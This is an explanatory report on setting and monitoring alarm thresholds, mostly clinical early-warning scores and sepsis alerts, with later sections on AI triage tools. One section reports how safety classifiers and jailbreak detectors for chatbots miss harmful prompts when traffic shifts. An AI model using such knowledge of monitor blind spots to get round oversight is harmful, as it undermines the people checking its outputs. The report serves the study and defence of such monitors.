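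Torbay Hospital in south-west England stopped using NEWS for a similar reason. Mylrea Lowndes, Mercer and Robinson (2014), in *Abandoning the National Early Warning Score in our district general hospital*, report that the score noticeably increased the number of patients staff had to escalate. Clinicians thought the increase was unwarranted and lost faith in the score, to a degree the paper calls potentially dangerous. In a snapshot of the 500-bed hospital, NEWS rated 46 patients as high risk, and a commercial score called ViEWS rated only 36 of them that way. The hospital switched to ViEWS.

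The useful finding is the loss of trust. The evidence that switching was safe is very thin, as it consists only of the authors' own view that the 10 downgraded patients gave no cause for concern. Even if none of the 10 was a severe case, up to a quarter of such patients could be (95% upper bound).

Other hospitals keep the score and let experienced nurses filter its alarms. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) studied this in a respiratory unit in Nottingham, using 765 admissions in which staff had logged at least one task about a deteriorating patient. On evenings, nights and weekends, 8,971 of 35,991 sets of measurements (25%) scored 5 or more. Only 586 of those (6.5%) led to an urgent medical review.

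Many people with lung disease have a high score even when stable, and others already had a treatment plan, so the remaining 8,385 alarms were not necessarily ignored emergencies. But a nurse who sets aside 14 of every 15 alarms makes many quick decisions, and Gonem and colleagues could not tell how many were mistakes.

The same nurses also found patients whom the threshold missed. Of 687 urgent reviews, 101 (15%) followed a score below 5. The 15% figure understates the share of severe cases below the threshold if staff overlooked some low-scoring patients. About 7% of the patients who never had an urgent review died in hospital, though further treatment may not have helped some of them.

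Overall, 58% of the reviews led to a change in treatment. The figure was lowest, at 38%, for patients who scored exactly 5. Gonem and colleagues suggest that nurses often escalated these patients because the protocol required it, whereas reviews at lower scores usually happened because a nurse was worried.

### Fitting the threshold to the staff available

Even staff who trust every alarm can examine only so many patients. Suppose a team can examine 20 patients a shift, and 10 patients on its wards are severely ill. At a high threshold, the alarm flags 20 patients, including 6 of the 10. At a lower threshold, it flags 60, including 9 of the 10. If the team sees patients in the order the alarms arrive, the lower threshold means it reaches only a third of the flagged patients and finds about 3 severe cases instead of 6.

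The team could examine the patients with the highest scores first, but those would be roughly the original 6. The patients whom the lower threshold was meant to help have low scores, so they would wait at the back of the queue. Lowering a threshold for an atypical group therefore does little unless the hospital also adds staff time or reserves some for that group.

In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) worked out how the best threshold depends on capacity. They used records of 85,160 patient encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, which were considering a new sepsis alert. The alert would notify a physician assistant who covers about 200 patients a shift. In the simulation, the clinician is prompted to check 60% of flagged patients and, because a colleague asks, 10% of unflagged ones. Success means finding a patient with sepsis in time to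 start treatment within the eight-hour shift.

The best threshold follows one of two rules, whichever flags more people. If the assistant has time to spare, the hospital should flag enough patients to fill it:

share to flag = (checks available per patient − 0.1) / 0.5

If time is short, the hospital should flag only the group that yields the most sepsis cases per check. For the sepsis score sold by the software company Epic, that was the top 8%. The two rules give these numbers for 200 patients:

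| Patients the assistant can check in a shift | Patients to flag |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16 |
| 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 80 |
| 80 | 120 |

A hospital that always flagged the same share of patients, such as the top 20% or top 40%, found up to 40% fewer sepsis cases in time than one that used the best threshold. It would need about 67% more staff time to make up the difference. Which score worked best also depended on how many patients the assistant could check. A model that ranked patients slightly worse overall than Epic's (81% against 83%) found up to 23% more cases when the assistant could check only 10 to 30.

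These results come from a simulation. Chan and colleagues estimated the 10% and 60% with a clinician at the hospital, and the study reports no separate figures for atypical patients. Maximising the total number of cases found could easily make these patients worse off, because a short-staffed hospital would raise its threshold and miss the lowest-scoring severe cases first.

In one extension of the model, however, the best threshold for everyone is lower if the groups that rarely get checked without an alarm are also at higher risk, because the checks that happen anyway go mostly to people who need them less. Patients whose severe illness leaves their readings normal may well be one such high-risk group.

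### A trigger on one extreme sign

A hospital can also keep its main threshold and add other routes to the second tier. The simplest is the single-sign trigger, which can help patients such as a transplant recipient who breathes 26 times a minute but has no fever and scores only 3 on NEWS2.

*Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, by Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, reported that the single-sign trigger created 40% more work for only 3% more detections, and these figures led the Royal College of Physicians to downgrade it. The yield was better among the frail patients in Belgium. Baeyens and colleagues found that on a 24-bed ward the trigger would catch one more event about every ten days, with about 14 more alarms.

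Staff in Nottingham seemed to give extreme readings more weight than they get in the total score. Among patients with a total of 3, staff escalated 2.8% of those whose points all came from one sign and 0.4% of the others. This difference reflects staff judgement and does not prove that these patients were in more danger. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* found that, among 1,586 urgent emergency patients, a single-sign system was more strongly linked with death than any NEWS2 cut-off, but that all of them predicted death poorly.

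A hospital could reduce the number of alarms by using the trigger only in groups whose illness tends to show in one sign, and only for that sign. Such a trigger does not help a patient whose readings are all normal.

### Worry as a trigger

Nurses and relatives notice things that a score leaves out. For *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting* (2019), Ede, Jeffs and colleagues spent 55 hours observing 12 wards in an English hospital trust. Nurses often spoke of patients who worried them but had not set off the alarm. On one ward, staff thought the two sickest patients were people with bleeding in the gullet, although neither had a high score.

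Many hospitals therefore let a nurse's concern trigger a review. *Early warning scores and critical care transfer* (Nestor, Donnelly and colleagues, 2021) describes a Dublin hospital where staff could call the emergency team for a score of 7, one extreme sign or any concern. They made 1,675 calls in three years, and 23% led to a transfer to critical care. But fewer than half of all transfers from the wards to critical care followed such a call. Doctors arranged the rest in other ways, so the hospital found those patients without the formal triggers.

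The Dublin team also had no funding of its own. Its members came from an intensive care unit that was already about full, so each call took them away from critically ill patients.

England has extended the right to call for help to patients and families. Martha Mills, aged 13, died of sepsis in 2021 after her mother repeatedly warned staff that Martha was getting worse. Under Martha's Rule, the policy named after her, patients, relatives and staff can ask a separate team for an urgent review at any hour if they feel nobody is responding to their concerns. Staff must also ask every inpatient daily whether they feel better or worse. *Martha's Rule and the perioperative team* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that all acute hospitals must have these measures in place by March 31, 2027.

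NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 13,481 calls in the first 19 months:

| Caller | Calls | Share about a patient who was deteriorating |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |

Of the 4,336 calls about deterioration, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist, and 1,930 to another change in treatment. This means that nearly one in five of all calls changed a deteriorating patient's care. Many of the other calls were about delayed tests or medicines, or poor communication, so they were not all wasted.

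From June 2025, hospitals recorded whether the last early warning score before a deterioration call would have triggered a review. In 1,816 of 2,255 calls (81%), it would not have. Of those 1,816 patients, 254 were then transferred and 994 had another change in treatment.

This is good evidence that acting on concern finds patients whom scores miss. But 81% is not the share of cases that scores miss, because families have less reason to call when a score has triggered a review. Hospitals also decided for themselves which calls counted as deterioration, and NHS England warns against using the data to compare the two methods.

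The extra work is small so far. In March 2026, the 216 hospital sites that reported had 1,180 calls, or between five and six each on average. By comparison, a NEWS2 threshold of 5 produced about 38 alarms a day for every 100 patients in the Birmingham records. Use is growing, and LBC's *Martha’s Rule to be extended to every hospital A&E department in England* reports 1,678 calls in July 2026. Emergency departments are due to join by March 2028, after a pilot at seven trusts produced 69 calls in eight months.

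Alarms based on concern also work less well for some groups, because they depend on someone who notices a change, knows about the service and feels able to call. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) describes a survey in which 32% of the public had heard of Martha's Rule, and people with higher education were four times as likely as others to know of it. An evaluation at three hospitals found barriers for isolated people, older adults, people with cognitive impairments and people who have difficulty with the language. For example, an 85-year-old with dementia and no visitors may have normal readings and nobody to report that she is not herself.

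The daily question reaches some of these patients because staff start the conversation. Where staff had asked the question, it was the reason for 448 of 1,854 deterioration calls, and 80% of those 448 led to a transfer or a change in treatment. NHS England does not publish how many patients said they felt worse but turned out to be fine, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

### Measuring again

A hospital can add a tier between doing nothing and calling a doctor, in which a nurse repeats the measurements within an hour. Gonem and colleagues cite an estimate of five minutes for a full set, which is much less time than a medical review takes.

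In the blunted group of 500 non-severe and 26 severely ill patients, the alarm flags 346 non-severe patients and 22 severe ones at the lower threshold. If a second set of readings leads nurses to pass on 80% of the flagged severe cases and 25% of the others, doctors see about 18 severe cases and 86 false alarms. At the original threshold, they would have seen 8 severe cases and 79 false alarms. The hospital finds more than twice as many severe cases for almost the same amount of doctors' time, plus about 31 hours of nursing.

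Those percentages are only assumptions, and the benefit depends on whether the second set contains new information. It can reveal a change that adds no points on NEWS2, such as a rise in a patient's oxygen supply from 2 litres a minute to 15. In Nottingham, among patients on 5 to 9 litres a minute, staff escalated 7.8% of those whose need had just risen and 2.6% of those whose need was stable. Measuring a patient's pulse again will not help if a drug keeps it at 80 throughout an illness.

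Repeat measurement also takes time that a patient with sepsis may not have, and it adds another stage at which staff can fail to escalate a case. Ede and colleagues found that when a patient's score stayed at the same mildly abnormal level, staff often did not raise the alarm again. A hospital can guard against this with a rule that a second abnormal set of observations automatically goes to a doctor, even if the score has not risen.

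### Checking a few patients at random

Some severely ill patients have normal readings, and nobody is worried about them. A hospital can find a few of them by having a clinician examine a random sample of unflagged patients every day. The audits described earlier use such samples to estimate how many cases an alarm misses. A permanent tier of random review also finds patients while there is still time to treat them.

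Examining unflagged patients at random takes a lot of clinician time for each severely ill patient found. If 10 of 1,000 unflagged patients are severely ill and a clinician examines 20 at random each day, the hospital will find one of the 10 about every five days, after 100 examinations. At ten minutes each, those examinations take nearly 17 hours.

The hospital can find more severe cases per examination by sampling suspected atypical groups more heavily. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients belong to such a group and include 5 of the 10 severe cases. If the clinician examines 10 patients from the group and 10 others, the average number of examinations needed to find a severe case falls to about 36. To estimate the total number of missed cases, the hospital must then count each severe case found in the group as 10 and each one found among the other patients as 90, because the clinician examined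 one in 10 of the group and one in 90 of the rest.

Some of the sample should always come from patients who seem entirely ordinary, since a group that nobody has identified can only turn up there. The clinician should examine them without seeing their scores. Otherwise a reassuring score may lead to the same mistake at the bedside as on the chart.

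## Checking thresholds when the population changes

Patients, treatments and instruments change, so a threshold that suited last year's patients may not suit this year's. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* describes the danger as a mismatch between the people whose data researchers used to link a measurement to a disease and the people who later depend on that link. Statisticians call such a change distribution shift. It can affect the mix of groups, the base rate, or the link between a signal and severity.

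### Three ways a population can change

The alarm in the report's first example caught 90% of typical severe cases and 40% of atypical ones. If the atypical group grows, overall sensitivity falls even though the alarm works exactly as well in each group as before:

| Atypical share of severe cases | Caught per 1,000 severe cases | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 850 | 85% |
| 20% | 800 | 80% |
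| 30% | 750 | 75% |
| 50% | 650 | 65% |

A manager who saw only the last column might lower the threshold for everyone. That would add false alarms among typical patients, even though the alarm had not become worse for them.

Overall sensitivity may barely change when the population does. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) tracked models that predict complications after surgery across 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. Women's share of the operations rose from 7.6% in 2013 to 11.5% in 2023. At the start, sensitivity was lower for women than for men, by 14 percentage points in the readmission model and 18 points in the pneumonia model. If women's share of the severe cases rose by the same 3.9 points, overall sensitivity would fall by only 0.5 and 0.7 points, but the number of women whose complications the models missed would rise by about half.

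If severe and non-severe cases look the same as before, a change in the base rate does not change sensitivity or the false-alarm rate at a given threshold, but it does change the best threshold. In the earlier bell-curve example, where a miss was 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for typical patients was 1 when 5% of them were severely ill and 0.22 when 20% were. If an epidemic raised the rate to 20%, a hospital that kept the threshold at 1 would miss 32 of the 200 severe cases in every 1,000 patients. At 0.22, it would miss about 8 but have about 200 more false alarms.

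*Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* describes a system trained on X-rays of which 48.4% were abnormal, compared with 27.9% at the hospital that used it. The system's F1 score, which averages sensitivity and the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.831 to 0.653. If sensitivity and the share of correct alarms were equal to begin with, the lower base rate alone would reduce the score to about 0.74, and so would explain only about half of the fall. Many of the missed cases were broken ribs and collarbones, which appeared in only 0.46% of the training images.

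A change in the link between signal and severity is the most dangerous kind. If a new drug blunted typical patients' response to illness to the level of the blunted group described earlier, sensitivity at a threshold of 1 would fall from 84% to 31%. The false-alarm rate would stay at 16%, so staff would notice nothing unusual about the alarms they answered.

The link between a risk score and actual risk can also weaken because treatment improves or a disease becomes milder. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, examined 431,017 hospital stays in Massachusetts. Among patients with sepsis from covid-19, 33.4% died in the first months of the pandemic and 14.9% in late 2022, while deaths from bacterial sepsis stayed at about 14.5%. A risk score fitted to the first wave would have greatly overstated covid-19 sepsis patients'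 risk of death two years later.

### The surge of sepsis alerts in 2020

Several of these changes can happen at once. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from Epic's sepsis model in four health systems before and after each system's first covid-19 case. The threshold was a score of 6 throughout, with at most one alert per patient per day.

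| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts, and two weeks later they had 1,504 alerts a day. The University of Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

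A change in the mix of patients explains part of the difference. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only from 9% to 14%. Their absence also cannot explain the extra 410 alerts a day, which must have come from new patients or existing ones with worse readings.

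Wong and colleagues did not check how many alerts were correct. The model may have responded properly to a hospital full of very ill people, in which case switching it off removed useful warnings. It may also have flagged patients for whom the usual response, designed for bacterial sepsis, was wrong. A jump in alarms is a good reason to investigate a threshold, but a hospital cannot tell from the jump alone whether to raise or lower it.

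### Comparing recent scores with old ones

The simplest monitor needs no information about who proved to be severely ill, so it can work within days:

1. Save a reference set of scores from a period when the alarm worked well.
2. Collect the most recent scores, such as the last 100.
3. For every possible score, find the share of each set that is at or below it.
4. Take the largest difference between the two shares.
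5. Investigate if that difference exceeds a limit.

Suppose 80% of the reference patients scored 2 or less on NEWS2, but only 55% of the last 100 patients did. If no other score gives a bigger difference, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is 25 percentage points. To set a limit for this statistic, the hospital can run the monitor on many stretches of old data in which nothing changed, record its largest value in each, and choose a limit that few of these values exceed.

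The number of recent scores matters. In tests on satellite images, *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that larger sets generally made a change easier to detect but delayed the result. The wait can be long for a small group. A hospital that sees two transplant patients a day needs 50 days to collect 100 scores from them.

Comparing data over too long a period can hide a change in the population. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, monitored a model that predicts deaths among patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They found no shift when they compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier years, but a moving 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

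### Adding up small changes

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is better suited to a small change that persists. Each week, the hospital takes the latest reading, subtracts the normal level and a small allowance for chance, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + reading − normal level − allowance)

One bad week adds little, but several in a row push the total over a limit. In the sepsis data, the normal share of patients with an alert was 9%. With an allowance of 1 point and a limit of 5, the total would have stayed at 0 through the week of the first covid-19 case, then risen to 1 the next week (11% of patients) and 6 the week after (15%). The chart would have signalled a change about three weeks after the first case, hardly sooner than the nurses in Michigan did. With daily readings, it would probably have signalled sooner.

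These settings are easy to choose in hindsight. Roy and colleagues used CUSUM charts to track the gap in error rates between groups of artificial patients. Whether a chart gave a false alarm or missed a real change depended much more on the set of patients than on the disease. They conclude that a limit tuned on one set does not transfer to another, so each hospital has to tune the chart on its own records.

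### A test that stays valid however often staff look

Repeated checks create false alarms. If nothing has changed and a hospital runs an independent test every month at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 46% (1 − 0.95^12). CUSUM charts usually control only the average time between false alarms, so a chart that runs long enough will give one.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, use a test based on betting, which limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm. The monitor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money. Before each new score arrives, it bets on whether the score will be high or low compared with the reference scores. The score then changes the money as follows:

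new money = old money × (1 + *b* × (*r* − 0.5))

Here *r* is the share of reference scores at or below the new score, and *b* is the size of the bet. With *b* = 1, a score at the 90th centile multiplies the money by 1.4 and one at the 10th centile multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, *r* averages 0.5 and no betting strategy makes a profit on average. The chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, so the hospital can investigate at 20 units and keep the false-alarm risk at or below 5% however long the monitor runs. If scores rose so much that every new one was at the 75th centile, the money would pass 20 units after 14 cases.

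The reference scores are only a sample, so Liu and colleagues deduct a small amount from every bet to allow for errors in them. A monitor that keeps betting therefore loses money during a long quiet period and must win it back after a change. To avoid this delay, they divide the money among many bettors who start at different times, so one who starts just after the change has lost nothing. After 4,000 to 8,000 quiet cases, this method detected changes two to five times as fast as earlier versions.

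Liu and colleagues prove that a monitor with this guarantee must take longer to detect later changes, and that the delay grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of quiet cases before the change. A longer quiet period offers more chances for a false alarm, so the monitor needs stronger evidence before raising an alarm.

### Faster detection or fewer false alarms

Every method involves the same trade-off, which is easiest to see in a chart of one group's missed cases. Suppose a hospital keeps a running score for the group, adding 2 points for each severe case the alarm misses and subtracting 1 for each it catches, but never going below zero. The alarm normally misses 20% of the group's severe cases, and then the miss rate rises to 50%.

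| Limit | Average number of severe cases before a false alarm | Average number of severe cases before the chart detects the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 27 | 6 |
| 6 points | 91 | 10 |
| 8 points | 254 | 14 |

If the group has 20 severe cases a year, a limit of 6 gives a false alarm about every four and a half years and takes nearly six months to detect the rise. A limit of 4 detects it in about three and a half months but gives a false alarm every 16 months. Here a false alarm only means someone reviews a threshold needlessly, whereas a delay may lead to deaths, so the lower limit is usually better.

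### When ordinary chatbot traffic changes

AI developers face the same problem with safety classifiers, models that score how likely a chatbot user's prompt is to be harmful. Leong (2026) applied the KS method to four of these classifiers in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, such as reworded requests or ones in Singlish, an English-based language spoken in Singapore.

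The monitor gave an alarm in all 800 streams. In 694 of them (87%), it did so only after the change and gave no alarm on a matching stream without a change. It needed 40 new prompts on average to detect the change when it compared the last 100 scores, and 46 when it compared the last 200, but the smaller window gave slightly more false alarms. The changes were easy to detect because most of the new prompts were harmful and all the old ones were harmless.

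Ordinary variety in prompts was harder to deal with. For one classifier, Leong set the monitor's limit using harmless prompts from a single source, then tested it on a harmless mixture that included computer code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. It fell to 2.6% when Leong reset the limit using the mixture.

In a simulation where 12% of prompts were of a new kind, a CUSUM chart detected the change after 88 prompts. The KS method took 1,421 prompts and detected the change in only 55% of streams. But the CUSUM chart gave a false alarm in every stream in one test on mixed harmless traffic, while its false-alarm rate was only 6.6% in another version of the test. Leong did not resolve this conflict. The betting test was no faster than the KS method when both had the same 500 reference scores (36 prompts against 28).

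Leong also tried to reset the classifiers' thresholds automatically after an alarm, without new labelled prompts, by giving more weight to old calibration prompts that resembled the new traffic. The method failed for three of the four classifiers because the old and new prompts looked so different that every old prompt got the minimum weight, and nothing in the output indicated the failure.

The method aims to include the correct label among those it allows for 90% of prompts. In one kind of test, simplifying the data to 32 numbers per prompt raised the share it achieved from 55.5% to 88.5% for the classifier Llama Guard 3. This is promising, but reweighting old data cannot replace new cases when the old data contain nothing like them.

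Two other papers show that thresholds transfer poorly between sets of ordinary prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a chatbot's safety training, on four language models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5%.

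Because the sample had only 200 prompts, chance could explain rates up to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that. An equally small sample of real users' prompts gave a better threshold, so the main problem was the kind of prompt.

Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5% but also reduced detection. On Llama-2, one detector's average detection rate across 12 types of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57%. Before the reset, its false-alarm rate on real users' prompts was at least 20%. Small differences in the threshold can also determine whether a detector catches a whole group. For one type of jailbreak, detection rose from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

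Even two collections of real conversations can differ too much to share a threshold. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set the thresholds of seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. At those thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. When the thresholds were set to flag 1% of the LMSYS prompts instead, the monitors flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts.

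The collection of chats used to set a threshold affects what the monitors miss. Of 344 harmful requests that a chatbot had been willing to answer, the WildGuard monitor missed 177 with the threshold set on WildChat and 258 with the one set on LMSYS. A developer who promises a 1% false-alarm rate should therefore say which traffic it applies to, and check the rate again when the users change.

### New inputs are not always harmful

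Comparing scores or readings can show that cases have become unfamiliar, but not whether the alarm has become worse. If a ward starts to admit many young people with broken legs, their readings will differ greatly from the reference set, but the alarm may work perfectly well for them. If a few older patients start taking a drug that slows the pulse, the overall readings will hardly change, but the alarm may miss those patients when they become ill.

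*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 14 datasets in which the cases had changed. It counted a change as harmful if the model's accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, which happened on seven datasets. One standard method, which compares the old and new data directly, detected most of the harmful changes. But it also gave an alarm every time on five of the seven harmless ones, including an income dataset on which accuracy had risen by 9 points.

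When the population changes, accuracy falls only if more cases come from the part where the model makes mistakes. A monitor without the correct answers cannot locate that part, so it reacts to a change in any part of the population.

Nguyen and colleagues' own method briefly retrains the model to contradict its original predictions on the new cases while staying correct on known old ones. This is easier when the model was unsure about the new cases, so success suggests that the change is harmful. The better of the method's two versions detected six of the seven harmful changes at least 99% of the time, but it also gave false alarms at least 92% of the time on two of the harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues chose some settings using data with known changes, so the results are probably better than they would be in practice.

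The method does not cover changes in how the signal relates to severity, which can happen without any change in the inputs. A hospital can find those changes only by learning what happened to patients. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift by its effect on performance and monitors the running error rate instead of the inputs. The error rate is the better measure, but outcomes arrive late, so a hospital needs to monitor both.

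### Rising misses behind a stable alarm rate

The alarm rate is the easiest number to watch, but it can stay nearly constant while the alarm misses more severe cases in a small group. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients a month, including 200 transplant recipients, of whom 10 become severely ill. The alarm flags 510 patients, including 8 of those 10. Then a new drug weakens the recipients' response to infection, and the alarm catches only 3. If other alarms stay the same, the total falls only from 510 to 505.

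The number of alarms falls from 510 to 505, and the alarm rate from 5.10% to 5.05%. Chance alone typically moves the monthly total by about 22, so nobody would notice the drop, but the number of missed transplant patients rises from 2 to 7.

Changes in testing can similarly harm particular groups. Subasri and colleagues found that when one Toronto hospital ordered fewer BNP tests, which are blood tests for heart failure, the model's ability to rank patients by their risk of death fell by 26 percentage points among people with diseases of the nervous system.

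Updating a model for the whole population does not reliably solve this. Davis and colleagues recalibrated their surgical models whenever overall calibration worsened. In the pneumonia model, the updates improved calibration more for men, who accounted for about 91% of operations, than for women. Accuracy had fallen faster for Black patients than for White patients, and the updates helped both groups but did not close the gap. In the readmission model, the updates restored overall accuracy and calibration but left sensitivity below its original level. A hospital should therefore check each group's missed cases before using an updated model.

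### A schedule for rechecking

| When | What to track in each group | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | Number of patients and alarm rate | A CUSUM alarm: review recent flagged and unflagged cases |
| Every month | Scores and main readings, compared with a reference set | A difference above the limit: look for the cause |
| Whenever a severe case comes to light | Whether the alarm caught it | The chart of missed cases reaches its limit: reset the threshold or add a signal |
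| Every quarter | Base rate, and missed cases found by random review | Sensitivity below the agreed minimum, or a clear change in the base rate: reset the threshold |
| Every year | The group's share of all severe cases, and any new pattern among missed cases | A growing or newly found group with many misses: consider a separate threshold |
| Before a new sensor, test, drug policy or software version | Old and new readings side by side, where possible | Enough patients would cross the threshold to change the missed-case or false-alarm rate: reset it before the switch |

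For very small groups, weekly rates are mostly noise, so the hospital should combine several months of data and review every missed case individually.

Before resetting a threshold, staff should find out what has changed. They can compare the scores of recent severe cases with those of earlier severe cases in the same group, and do the same for non-severe cases. If both look the same as before, the link between score and severity has probably held. A change in the mix of groups then calls for new staffing plans, and perhaps a separate threshold for a group that used to share one. If the base rate has also changed, staff should update the risk attached to each score and continue to flag patients at the same level of risk.

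If severe cases now score lower than they used to, the old calibration data for that group are misleading, and adding more old data will not help. The hospital has to collect data from new severe cases, which may take months. In the meantime, it can use a cautious threshold for that group and examine more of the group's unflagged patients. If the extra alarms overwhelm staff, a quick second set of measurements can reduce the number that reach a doctor, which is safer than switching the alarm off.

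## What carries over to learned triage and monitoring systems

Most of the evidence on atypical cases comes from handwritten scoring rules, such as NEWS2. In a learned system, machine learning fits the scoring rule to data, and many learned systems take free text as input instead of a fixed list of vital signs. Researchers have now tested enough of them to compare their failures with those of older scores.

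### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a consumer tool for health questions, including how soon to see a doctor. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test results or vital signs. They ran each of the 60 cases in 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race and sex, for 960 answers in total. The prompt required an answer at one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department now.

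For half of the cases, three physicians considered only one level correct. ChatGPT Health chose that level in 93% of answers about cases that could wait weeks and 77% of those about cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours. It did so in only 35% of answers about cases suited to home care and 48% of those about emergencies.

It undertriaged the emergency in 33 of 64 answers, or 52%. But all 64 answers concern just two illnesses: an asthma attack that four uses of an inhaler had not relieved, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic.

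| Emergency | Undertriaged with test results | Undertriaged with symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Because the 16 variants of one case are not independent, the 52% is a poor estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies in general. The asthma result is still worrying because it resembles the failures of older alarms. The patient's carbon dioxide was only slightly raised. During an asthma attack, fast breathing usually lowers carbon dioxide, so a level near the healthy range can mean the patient is tiring. ChatGPT Health's explanations mentioned this warning sign but discounted it, for example because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

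The tool did not undertriage in any of its 128 answers about four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, says in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the tool struggled when there was an "element of time", meaning it misjudged how long a patient could wait. A reviewer in the paper's published *Peer Review File* (2026) suspected that the mix of cases in the training data was the cause. That would be similar to setting a threshold on typical patients, but the study did not test this.

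Comments from friends or family also affected the advice. When two adjacent levels were acceptable, the advice shifted in 32 of 240 answers with such a comment and 8 of 240 without one. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 from a model that compares answers within the same case, while the raw counts give about 4.5. Some comments played the symptoms down and others played them up, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts after a comment, 30 stayed within the acceptable range, so this weakness seems less dangerous than the odds ratio suggests.

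ChatGPT Health also has an alarm for suicide risk, a banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. It appeared in only 4 of 14 test cases. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes Nadkarni calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The banner appeared in one of the six cases where the person had active suicidal thoughts and named a method, and in three of the other eight, but chance could easily produce that difference. Better evidence comes from variants of one case in which the patient's message named a method. The banner appeared in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 that added normal blood results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

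### How the answer format changes the miss rate

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in real use. According to Medical Economics, the company said that the tool is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access to it while work on its safety continued. Mount Sinai's announcement gives ChatGPT Health about 40 million daily users, but Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) explains that this is the number of people who ask ChatGPT about health in any form.

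Independent researchers then examined how much the format mattered. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the original prompt and three alternatives:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies undertriaged |
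|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four levels, with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

Every free-text "miss" was advice that the graders, two language models, had placed in the 24-to-48-hour level. Much of it told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to an emergency department if, for example, blood sugar was high. The four-level scale has no level for same-day care, so the graders had to round it down. A clinician who reviewed a sample of answers also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department. Without the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's undertriage rate falls from 52% to 16% (5 of 32).

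In an earlier experiment, the format had the opposite effect. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave models another asthma case, repeating it 25 times in each format. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care every time in free text and never when it had to pick a letter. A miss rate from a single format is therefore weak evidence in either direction. The study's results don't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it, and the study did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

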